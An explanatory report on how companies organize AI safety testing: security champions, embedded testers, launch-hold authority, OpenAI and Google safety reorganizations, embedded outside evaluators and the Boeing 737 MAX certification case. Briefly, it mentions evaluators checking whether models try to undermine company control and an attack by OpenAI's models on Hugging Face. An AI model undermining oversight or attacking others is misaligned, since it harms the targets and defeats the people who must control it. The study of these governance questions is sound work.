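Some researchers have studied security tools using diffusion of innovations, a theory Everett Rogers first developed to explain how farmers took up new breeds of corn. According to the theory, people are more likely to adopt something if they can see others using it. A security tool usually runs on one person's screen, so it is harder for others to notice than a mobile phone, which its owner uses in public.

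Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*, tried to measure how much this matters. Members of the group had already interviewed 42 professional developers. Those who dealt with security experts felt more personally responsible for security, and everyone whose employer required security tools used them. Developers at some companies thought new security tools were "cool". The interviews didn't show which of these influences a manager should work on first, so the researchers used a survey.

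A survey covered developers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists for users of security tools. Respondents said how often they used such tools and rated their agreement with statements about themselves, the tools and their workplace. Answers to 39 of 70 questions predicted whether someone used the tools. The strongest predictor was agreement with "I have seen what others do using security tools", with an odds ratio of 4.46.

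The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of a group use security tools, the odds that a member uses them are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 4.46 means that each extra point of agreement on the five-point scale multiplies the odds by 4.46. In this example, one extra point would raise the odds to about 1.1, which corresponds to 53% of people using the tools. The share of users more than doubles, but it isn't multiplied by 4.46, which would make it 89%.

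The table repeats the calculation for other statements in the survey. The 20% starting point is only an illustration.

| What the developer agreed with | Odds ratio per point of agreement | Share using tools after a one-point rise, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 | 53% |
| Superiors expect them to use the tools | 4.37 | 52% |
| People who use the tools have more prestige | 3.16 | 44% |
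| Organization often holds training on the tools | 2.65 | 40% |
| Often interacts with people who help improve security | 2.12 | 35% |
| Works on software for which security is very important | 1.49 | 27% |

The last row suggests that telling developers how much safety matters won't do much by itself. Contact with people who help with security is probably the closest item to having a specialist nearby, and it predicted tool use less strongly than seeing others use the tools. That seems to favor champions, who can show their colleagues a test during ordinary work. However, a manager's expectations predicted tool use almost as well as seeing others use the tools, and a company can set those expectations without embedding anyone.

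These correlations don't show that seeing a colleague use a tool causes anyone to adopt it. Developers who already use security tools may seek out others who do. A company that cares about security may also hire people who would use the tools anyway and seat them together. Witschey and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't establish causes, although they think their interviews support some causal links.

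Another problem is that the respondents came from both companies and mailing lists. At the companies, 130 of 194 respondents never or almost never used security tools, while 59 of the 61 from the mailing lists used them at least occasionally. Members of a tool's mailing list have probably read about how other people use it, and as many as 61 of the 141 people who rated the top statement came from those lists. Some of the association may therefore reflect the difference between mailing-list members and company employees.

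The measure could also overstate use. Respondents reported their own behavior, and the category for the most frequent use included people whose code a tool checked automatically, even if they never read a warning.

When the researchers modeled all 39 factors together, seeing others use the tools was still the strongest predictor of use, with an odds ratio of 3.69. But a very similar statement, that it was easy to observe others using the tools, now predicted less use, with an odds ratio of 0.34. The researchers suspected this might come from how they had filled in missing answers. The survey is therefore a better guide to which influences are worth testing than to their exact size.

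Even if colleagues do influence one another this way, a company may not need champions to benefit from it. Witschey and colleagues suggest pair programming, in which two developers work on the same code together, and demonstrations by developers. If a champion ran tests alone and filed the results, colleagues would see little of the work. Automatic AI safety tests are even less visible, but a champion could show the team the worst new failure at its weekly meeting.

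### What happened when companies appointed champions

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends champions mainly because security teams usually have fewer people than development teams. Its *Security Champions Program* says that a champion in each team helps security work reach more developers.

*Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023) is one of the larger studies of champions. It included a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at Visma, a Norwegian software company. Champions who had volunteered differed from those the company had assigned in their motivation and in how they described their tasks. The study also found problems with introducing champions to the role, communicating with them and training them.

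A survey of champions can show what the job is like, but without a comparison group it can't show whether their teams produce safer software than teams without champions. The difference between volunteers and assigned champions suggests that a company can learn little from counting its champions. If the invented company asked for volunteers and got them in 25 of its 40 teams, the other 15 might be the teams least interested in safety. If it then assigned champions to those 15, some of those champions might do very little.

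Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, came closer to measuring results. They followed the appointment of champions in five software teams at a large e-commerce company and used OWASP SAMM, a scoring scheme for security practices, to see which practices the teams had adopted. They also held 15 interviews with champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between the teams. The champions differed in their security knowledge and commitment to the role, but they agreed that the company's security experts and management gave them too little support.

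The researchers conclude that a company has to do more than appoint people. That seems right, but five teams are too few to show what made the difference. The team with the best champion might also have had the most patient manager or the newest code. Schemes like SAMM also score teams on the security practices they follow, and a team can follow more of them without having fewer security holes.

These complaints don't seem limited to one company. In a presentation on security champions, Opdenbusch (2025) lists obstacles that researchers have identified, including conflicting responsibilities, lack of time, missing management support and the need for different security skills in different parts of a business. The last could be a bigger problem for AI safety testing, since a champion on a medical assistant would need quite different training from one on an image generator.

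Much more data comes from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study of what companies do about software security. *Infiltrating Security into Development*, by Weir, Migues and colleagues, reports that researchers have gathered data since 2008 on the use of 121 security activities. The article by Weir, Migues and Williams that recommends satellites draws on data from 211 companies over 12 years and identifies 11 widely adopted activities as a starter set.

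BSIMM is good evidence of what companies do, but weaker evidence of what works. Companies with large security budgets can afford champions along with many other things, so even if they had fewer security holes, it would be hard to tell whether champions were the reason. McGraw, who co-wrote the first study, says in *BSIMM* that it is not a "how to" guide.

Some of the people and companies that promote BSIMM have a commercial interest in software security. Sammy Migues, another of its founders, worked for Synopsys, which sold software security products, when he co-wrote the two articles. McGraw described BSIMM in 2026 as an offering of Black Duck, a software security company. Secure Code Warrior, a training company, matches BSIMM activities to features of its product, including one for finding potential members of a satellite. SAFECode, an industry group, calls champions a common ingredient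 of its members' successful security programs, though unsuccessful programs may well have had champions too. Champions may still work, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

### How to find out whether champions work

An experiment would be more convincing. *Security Incentivization* (2026) tested small payments instead of champions, but the same design could be used to test champions. The researchers divided 84 computing students in Austria into 14 software teams. Eight teams had an incentive to reduce security problems, and the other six had one to improve the general quality of their code. Because both groups had an incentive, a difference in security between them would be easier to attribute to what the incentive rewarded than to having one.

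The invented company could run a similar trial by appointing champions in 20 of its 40 teams, chosen at random, and in the rest six months later. It could then compare the share of reported failures that each group fixed. If fix rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across teams, a trial with 40 teams would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 18 points. With 14 teams, the improvement would have to be more than 30 points for the same chance, and a trial with five teams would detect only very large effects.

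The company should also compare champions with other ways of spending the same money. In his doctoral research, Weir (2020) developed structured workshops for whole development teams and found that they could improve a team's security at a reasonable cost without help from security professionals. Because everyone takes part, the team keeps the knowledge when one person changes jobs. But somebody still has to run the tests after the workshops end.

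### Responsible AI staff in product teams

In AI, the closest evidence comes from people working on fairness and other harms. Rakova and colleagues interviewed some practitioners who worked inside product teams. These practitioners said they often had to describe their results using the team's standard measures, such as clicks, new users or the share of customers who leave. These measures can make good safety work look bad. If a tester stops a chatbot from encouraging lonely users to talk all night, time spent in the product will fall, and a manager who looks only at that number may think the tester has damaged the product.

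Fourteen of the 26 interviewees pursued their projects without a team. One said that many of the volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. A data scientist who had volunteered said that more senior people made the decisions and "weren't open for scrutinization". Other interviewees thought that people listened to their concerns because of their own seniority, so a junior champion who found the same failure might be ignored.

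In a few cases, champions persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a priority for the whole organization. One person collected screenshots of a system's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were close to release. So champions can help start a central team as well as extend one, although some of these volunteers risked their careers.

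The interviewees also named arrangements that they said helped, including roles embedded in product groups and roles that worked across them. Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy that similarly recommends having a privacy professional who works across departments and building expertise within business units. However, they found their interviewees through personal recommendations, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States. Because the interviews cover only what practitioners found useful in late 2019, they can't show which roles made products safer.

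Microsoft's mixed design is much larger than most of the programs in these studies. Its responsible AI champions work with leaders in each division, who support the corporate vice presidents on a Responsible AI Council. The company's president and its chief technology officer lead the council, which has quarterly oversight meetings. On paper, then, a champion with a problem has a fairly clear way to reach people who can act on it.

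People outside Microsoft's central team do seem to refer difficult cases to it. Microsoft reports that more than 450 cases went through its special review for sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026. About 30% of them (roughly 135) came from members of its responsible AI community who build custom systems for customers. The figure doesn't show how many cases these members should have submitted, and they may not be typical of champions elsewhere in the company.

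Microsoft reports that more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on identifying threats to AI agents, but attendance doesn't show that they tested their products differently afterwards. Microsoft could check whether its champions make a difference by comparing how many failures teams fix before and after gaining an active champion.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested something like a champion in teams of AI agents. They gave software tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, and the teams usually produced less safe software. Making one agent the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the code, often helped, and it worked most reliably together with a written safety specification. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. Because the study tested only AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models, the results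 may not apply to people.

### What champions need

Without protected time, champions may lose testing hours to their ordinary work. If they lost half, the invented company's champions would examine at most 8 changes a month instead of 16. The loss would probably be worst just before a big launch, when the product is changing most and everyone is busy. A manager can reduce this risk by giving champions fewer other tasks and counting testing in their performance reviews.

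Champions also need experts to turn to, which the e-commerce champions felt they lacked. If the invented company's central specialists gave each champion two hours of help a month, they would use 80 of their 960 hours, about the time it takes to examine two changes. That would be worthwhile if the champions properly examined anywhere near 16 changes, but not if they managed only one or two. Specialists can save time by giving champions ready-to-run tests. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft's RAMPART software turns red teams' findings into repeatable tests. Champions can also help one another, but Opdenbusch lists a lack of communication channels between them as another common obstacle.

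Support from management has to include money and clear expectations. OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* describes a company that started a program mainly to show stakeholders progress. It called some employees champions but gave them no training, time or budget, and nobody knew what the program was supposed to achieve.

Finally, a champion needs a way to report a serious failure to someone outside the product team. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees named escalation to management as one of the arrangements that helped them. The company should decide in advance which failures qualify, who receives the report and how soon that person must answer. Suppose a champion discovers that an assistant shows customers one another's medical records, and her manager wants to release it anyway. Without an agreed way to report this, she would have to find a senior person willing to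 listen while the launch went ahead.

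## Who can delay a launch when testers belong to the product organization?

If the champion finds a senior person to tell about the leaking medical records, that helps customers only if this person can stop the launch. When testing belongs to the product organization, the person with that power is often the executive who promised the launch date.

Where a tester works and whom she reports to are separate choices, which gives a company four possible combinations.

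| | Product executive sets her pay | Someone outside the product organization sets her pay |
|---|---|---|
| Works with the product team | Hears about features early, but bad news may cost her | Hears about features early and can speak more freely |
| Works elsewhere | Hears late and still depends on the product executive | Speaks freely, but may learn of a launch in its last week |

The combination at the top right looks best, but it is hard to maintain. A head of safety who writes the tester's performance review sees little of her daily work, so he will probably ask the product team how she is doing, which gives that team some influence over her pay again.

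None of the four combinations gives the tester authority to delay a launch. A tester who sits beside the developers and reports to a sympathetic boss in another department may still only be able to give advice.

### Deadlines and late invitations

The main argument against putting testers under product managers is that they will give way to deadlines. This can happen even when everyone is careful. Suppose a two-week delay to fix the refund assistant would cost the invented company $200,000 in sales. Without the fix, there is a 5% chance of a failure that would cost the company $10 million in wrong refunds, fines and lost customers. The expected loss is $500,000, so the company should wait. But if only a tenth of that loss would come out of the product team's budget, the team's expected loss is $50,000, and launching on time looks better to the team. The harm to customers would strengthen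 the case for waiting further, but it may not appear in anybody's budget.

A tester whose bonus depends on the product team's results has the same reason to launch as the rest of the team. She works every day with people who may have given up weekends to meet the launch date. Even if she never hides a failure, she might decide that a doubtful result can wait for the next version.

One argument for embedding testers is that distant testers often learn about a product too late to change it. If a repair takes three weeks, a tester who hears about the feature eight weeks before launch can ask for it without moving the date, but one who hears a week before launch has to ask for a two-week delay. Distant testers therefore need more authority than embedded ones to get the same repair, yet they often have less influence over the team.

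Early access makes these conflicts rarer but can't prevent them all, because some failures appear only when the parts of a product work together. Someone still has to decide what to do when a tester finds such a failure in the last week before launch.

### Ethics staff who had to persuade

Large technology companies have tried employing specialists who advise product teams but can't give them orders. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes a study of these specialists by Sanna Ali and three colleagues. Ali interviewed 25 people in the industry, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Their employers had between 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of staff.

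Senior leaders at these companies had published principles, but the product teams decided for themselves how far to follow them. Ali compares the leaders to a school principal who announces a policy but has little control over what happens in each classroom. The ethics staff had to "sell" their services to one product manager after another, and succeeded with some teams but not others.

Products went out without the ethics staff's advice for several reasons. Some product teams didn't want to work with the staff, who had no power to insist. Others thought making a product fairer would reduce its use. Some teams asked for advice so close to launch that the ethics staff had the time or backing for only a few of the necessary fixes. Sometimes the ethics staff asked management to delay a launch, and the manager in charge refused.

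The late invitations support the case for embedding, but a tester who had been in every planning meeting would still have been refused a delay. Ali concluded that ethics staff need formal authority, because product teams can ignore someone who approaches them as an equal.

Some companies had a more formal process. The product team filled in an impact assessment early in development, and the ethics team reviewed it. If the product had a sensitive use, such as bail or sentencing decisions, the two teams worked together to examine whether it might treat some groups unfairly. If it might, the ethics team took part in development from start to finish. Ali prefers this arrangement, although she warns that product teams could treat the assessment as a formality.

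Some interviewees also proposed bonuses for teams that made a product less biased or cancelled one with a serious problem. In the refund example, a bonus like this would offset some of what the product team loses by waiting. It might also tempt a team to exaggerate a problem to collect the bonus for fixing it.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, asked whether AI ethics work at technology companies had become more effective as it matured. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who did this work or had done it within the previous three years, including engineers, product and project managers, and researchers. They examined separately whether these people could establish regular practices and whether those practices changed products.

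They often established the practices by getting steps added to the release process, standardizing documentation and building tools that several teams could use. They had much less influence over what the products did. They had no authority over the products, depended on support from leaders, and found it hard to convince anyone about harms that hadn't happened yet. Their goals also conflicted with product teams' goals, including over features and deadlines.

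Ethics staff could persuade product teams by arguing that a change would help the company comply with regulation or that it would improve the product's quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics" because product teams tend not to act on concerns that fit neither argument. A tester who finds that a product leaks medical records can make both arguments. But if she finds that a companion chatbot gradually discourages people from seeing their friends, she may have neither, since the chatbot may be legal and its users may rate it highly.

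Ethics staff can sometimes use another department's authority. Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research on "piggybacking", in which staff add their own questions to a review the company already requires, such as the privacy review. Product teams can't skip that review, even if they would ignore an invitation from the ethics team. This could work for AI safety tests too, if the privacy reviewers know what to do with a bad result.

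Both studies rely on interviews, mostly with the people who wanted the changes. The managers who refused to delay a launch might have described some of the requests as minor or badly supported. The studies are therefore good evidence that the staff who wanted changes lacked authority, but they can't show how many harmful products a company would have stopped by giving these staff more authority.

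### OpenAI and Google move their safety staff

In 2026, two of the largest AI developers changed who their safety staff report to. These cases mostly concern tests of frontier models, a company's most capable models, so they are better evidence about independence than about how to spread testing across 40 product teams.

The first change became public in July, when Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one executive. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under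 a research leader.

There is a reasonable case for a merger like this. Safety staff who work closely with researchers can examine a model while it is still in training, when it is easier to change. One executive can also move people from research to safety without negotiating with another department. But that executive is then responsible for both research progress and safety, and may settle disagreements between the two before anyone more senior hears about them.

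In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's summary of the report for The Next Web, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin argued that no single team had a complete view of the risks any longer.

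An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called head of safety. The Next Web added this response the day after publication and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

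The two accounts differ less than the headline suggests. In both, subject leaders are responsible for different risks, and the accounts differ mainly on whether people who share a boss still make up a team. This can matter because a model might be slightly below the level of concern in both cybersecurity and self-improvement, yet be dangerous with the two abilities combined. Somebody has to consider both results together, and under OpenAI's account that would presumably be Jain. If the July structure still applies, her reporting line leads to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

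Google moved its safety staff in the opposite direction, away from the people who build its models. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported in late August that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave Google DeepMind in early September and join global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a news item on the Russian site iXBT, the team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

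In principle, the move could make the team more independent, because the executives who want to release a model would no longer be in charge of the people assessing it. But DIGITIMES reports that some people inside Google feared the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports worries about access.

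Those fears are plausible. A global affairs department has reasons to dislike an alarming result, particularly if it is trying to persuade a government that the company needs no new rules. Testers who leave the product organization become independent of product deadlines, but they may then depend on an executive with a different interest in the result. The team could also lose the informal contact through which it learns when a new model is coming. Google could reduce that risk by guaranteeing the team access to models during training.

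The two companies' organization charts show who would hear an appeal, but not who can delay a release. A safety team under a research executive could have a firm right to stop a launch, and a separate department could have none.

### Outside assessors with desks inside

AI companies have also tried to combine access with independence by bringing in outside testers. The older arrangement gave these testers little of either. In June, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

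Outside tests also tended to happen late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release couldn't have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors that use. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since it sells or supplies this kind of assessment, but its point about timing matches what Ali heard from ethics staff.

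Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

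OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with agreements covering four organizations. METR is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a specialist contractor.

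The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
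| Publication | Own conclusions, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment for the work. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

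Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work. It also describes a restriction: Apollo's six assessors can publish what they learn in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction may protect employees from careless quotation, but it also means the public may never learn of candid hallway remarks, which are one of the main benefits of working inside a company.

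Critics think these terms fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose credible organizations and wasn't forced to do so. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

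Gyges (2026) criticized Anthropic's arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in September before Anthropic announced the details. He argued that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. He also pointed to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Testers embedded in product teams have the same problem with their colleagues, and working for an outside employer doesn't remove it.

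METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

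That is some evidence of independent judgment. However, METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. That was too late to delay the earlier decision, though the disagreement can still influence the next one.

Redactions also limit how far anyone else can check the work. In November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about redactions in another METR report, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She refused to give the committee the full version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

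These assessors have access and can publish their conclusions, which puts pressure on a company but doesn't let them stop a release. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI comes closer to giving an assessor that power. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee receives the unredacted findings. A product company could copy this without outside assessors by letting its own testers send serious findings to a board committee.

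### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

Aviation has a much longer history of asking a company's own employees to judge its products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft meets safety rules, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees resembled embedded testers because the company paid them, but they also had a formal duty to the FAA.

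This arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report of September 2020 that the oversight structure created inherent conflicts of interest. It documented several cases in which Boeing's authorized representatives, employees who act for the FAA, failed to pass on important information. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In other cases, a representative raised a concern inside Boeing, but it did not reach the FAA or lead to an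 adequate design change.

In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee also obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. This suggests that a formal duty to the regulator didn't protect them from pressure by the people who managed their careers.

The FAA's distance from Boeing's work also caused trouble. The agency had the power to refuse certification, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that it had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS when it certified the aircraft. The inspector general also concluded that Boeing's structure didn't ensure that the representatives, who knew the software, were independent enough. The House committee described FAA managers overruling their own technical experts at Boeing's request, so even the agency's power to refuse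 certification wasn't always secure.

Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue, with improvements. Defenders of delegation can point out that the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, and that the agency would need far more engineers to do all the checking itself. The two crashes can be evidence that delegation failed without establishing that fully central checking would have done better.

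Congress kept delegation but passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over the people who could act on its behalf and banned interference with their work. Boeing also changed how it managed them. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that the changes had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about salaries and the order of furloughs.

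An AI company can apply that finding directly. If an embedded tester formally reports to the head of safety, but a product manager still influences her raise or decides whose job is cut first, she isn't very independent. The comparison has limits. The FAA is a government agency that can ground an aircraft, while most AI products have no equivalent regulator. Aircraft also change more slowly than products that add features twice a month.

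### A limited power to hold a launch

A company may not want to let a tester block a launch indefinitely, since she could be wrong and loses little if the launch is late. It can let her place a temporary hold instead. For example, she might be able to delay a release for up to five working days, during which an executive outside the product organization has to extend the hold or overrule it in writing. The product team gets a quick answer, and the executive can't later claim not to have known about the problem.

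This works only if holds are fairly rare. If testers hold 4 of the 80 monthly changes and the executive spends two hours on each, reviewing them takes one day a month. The crude rule described earlier, which blocks any release with more failures than the last one, would hold about 28 changes a month even if none affected safety. Reviewing those would take 56 hours, and the executive would probably start approving them without reading the evidence.

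The power to delay a launch could also damage the tester's relationship with her team. Developers may stop telling her about half-finished features if they think she will use it against them. If a launch is blocked automatically for failures that nobody would defend, this risk is smaller, because the tester only reports a fact that her colleagues can check. For other failures, her colleagues would know that she had to use her own judgment.

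## What happens when adoption is shallow?

Adoption is shallow when a team installs a safety test but never runs it on the new version of its product, or runs it and never opens the results. If the team behind a refund assistant does this and the new version has a failure, the tester can't hold the launch over it because she doesn't know about it.

### From installing a test to fixing a failure

For a test to make a product safer, someone has to install it, run it on the changes that matter, read the results and fix the failures. Someone should then rerun it to check that the fixes worked. Adoption can stop at any of these stages, and some of the GitHub projects described earlier seem to have stopped after configuring an AI reviewer.

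Suppose the invented company's products contain 100 failures that a new test would detect if someone ran it. Of the 40 product teams, 36 (90%) install the test, and they run it on 60% of their risky changes. Someone reads half of the failures it detects, and developers fix 40% of those. The share of detectable failures that developers fix is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.108

Developers therefore fix about 11 of the 100 failures, while the company's dashboard reports 90% adoption.

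| Stage | Share that passes this stage | Failures left out of 100 | Failures fixed if this stage alone reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team installs the test | 90% | 90 | 12 |
| Team runs it on the risky change | 60% | 54 | 18 |
| Someone reads the failure | 50% | 27 | 22 |
| Developer fixes it | 40% | 11 | 27 |

Persuading the last four teams to install the test would fix only one more failure. Getting people to read every result would double the number fixed, and also getting them to fix everything they read would raise it to 27. If a second run showed that a fifth of the repairs hadn't worked, the original 11 would fall to about 9.

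The calculation assumes that every team's products are equally risky. If the four teams without the test had 30 of the 100 failures instead of 10, developers would fix only about 8. Each rate must also be a share of the failures that passed the previous stage. If the 40% were a share of all detected failures, read or unread, multiplying by the reading rate would count the same loss twice, and the right answer would be about 22. The total also doesn't measure severity. Eleven repairs might be a good result if they included every leak of customer data.

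### Choosing a score after seeing the results

A team can run a test and read the results without learning much from them. For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues asked 30 machine learning practitioners to work out whether a model could predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty of them had already used Fairlearn or AIF360, free toolkits that measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. They did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one, and then did a similar task with it.

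Twelve of the 30 applied every fairness metric available in the toolkits without considering what each one meant. They accepted a model if certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values.

The choice of metric matters because a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a hospital's model might flag equal shares of men and women as likely to be readmitted, but miss far more of the women who are readmitted than of the men. If a model had an even chance of passing each of five independent metrics, it would have a 97% chance of passing at least one. Real metrics are usually related, so the chance would be lower, but a team that chooses its metric after seeing the scores can still defend many bad models.

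The study doesn't show that anyone picked a metric to get a model approved. Many of these participants seem not to have known what the metrics meant. The task was also artificial, because no hospital was going to use the model and a third of the participants had only just learned about the toolkit. One participant did think the problem was common at work, saying "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox".

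An AI safety team could do the same with automated judges. Two of the judges compared earlier caught 23% and 64% of the same unsafe answers, so switching from the second to the first could make a product look much safer. A central team can prevent this by recording the judge, the prompts and the pass mark before anyone runs the test.

### Hiding warnings

Developers can also suppress a warning, which means telling the tool to stop reporting it, usually by adding a special comment to the code. This is often reasonable because it lets people concentrate on the warnings that matter.

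*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 warning suppressions in 46 popular Python projects, or about one for every six files. More than a third concerned coding conventions, such as naming. About 10% concerned bugs and errors that could occur when the program runs, and 0.5% concerned security.

The researchers examined ten of the projects more closely and found that 952 of their 1,873 suppressions no longer hid any warnings. Sometimes a developer had fixed the problem and left the comment behind. A leftover comment can hide a new warning later. In 59 cases, a suppression came to hide more warnings than before, at least 184 in total. One comment at the top of a file initially hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, some over a thousand lines away. In 36 of the 59 cases, different people had edited the file at the two points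 in time, so the second person may not have known about the suppression.

It's unclear how much harm this did. The 56 warnings were about a coding convention in a file of tests, and the study doesn't report how many of the hidden warnings concerned serious faults.

Researchers disagree about how often developers suppress warnings because the tool is wrong. Hu and colleagues gathered reasons from project records, from developers, and from students who explained why they had left warnings unfixed. False positives accounted for 34% of the reasons overall. In the Python projects alone, developers had understood the warning and decided not to act on it in 100 of 206 cases, compared with 63 false positives. Most of those decisions were about coding conventions, but in 26 cases the developers thought the fix was too much work for an unimportant problem.

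*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) found far fewer false positives. The researchers studied 1,425 Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, and judged about 700 suppressions in two samples by reading the code. Only 4% to 5% were false positives, while 27% to 34% were correct warnings that developers had left unfixed. The rest needed no change, often because the tool had made an assumption that didn't hold for that code. Other researchers might count many of these as false positives, which would bring the two studies' results much closer. Under either definition, a sizeable minority of suppressions hide problems that developers could have fixed.

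A product team can suppress an AI safety failure by marking a prompt as a known problem or removing it from the test. The scope of these exemptions matters. For example, a team that makes a writing assistant might exempt all medical prompts because users rarely ask medical questions. If the assistant later gains a feature that explains medical test results, the exemption will hide failures in that feature.

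A company can require each exception to have a reason, an owner and an expiry date. Some makers of code-checking tools have taken steps in this direction. Microsoft (2025) announced better tracking of suppressed warnings and their justifications in its C++ checker, so that teams can audit them. In *RFR*, a message on a Java developers' mailing list, Joelsson (2025) quotes a proposal for a compiler warning about suppressions that hide nothing.

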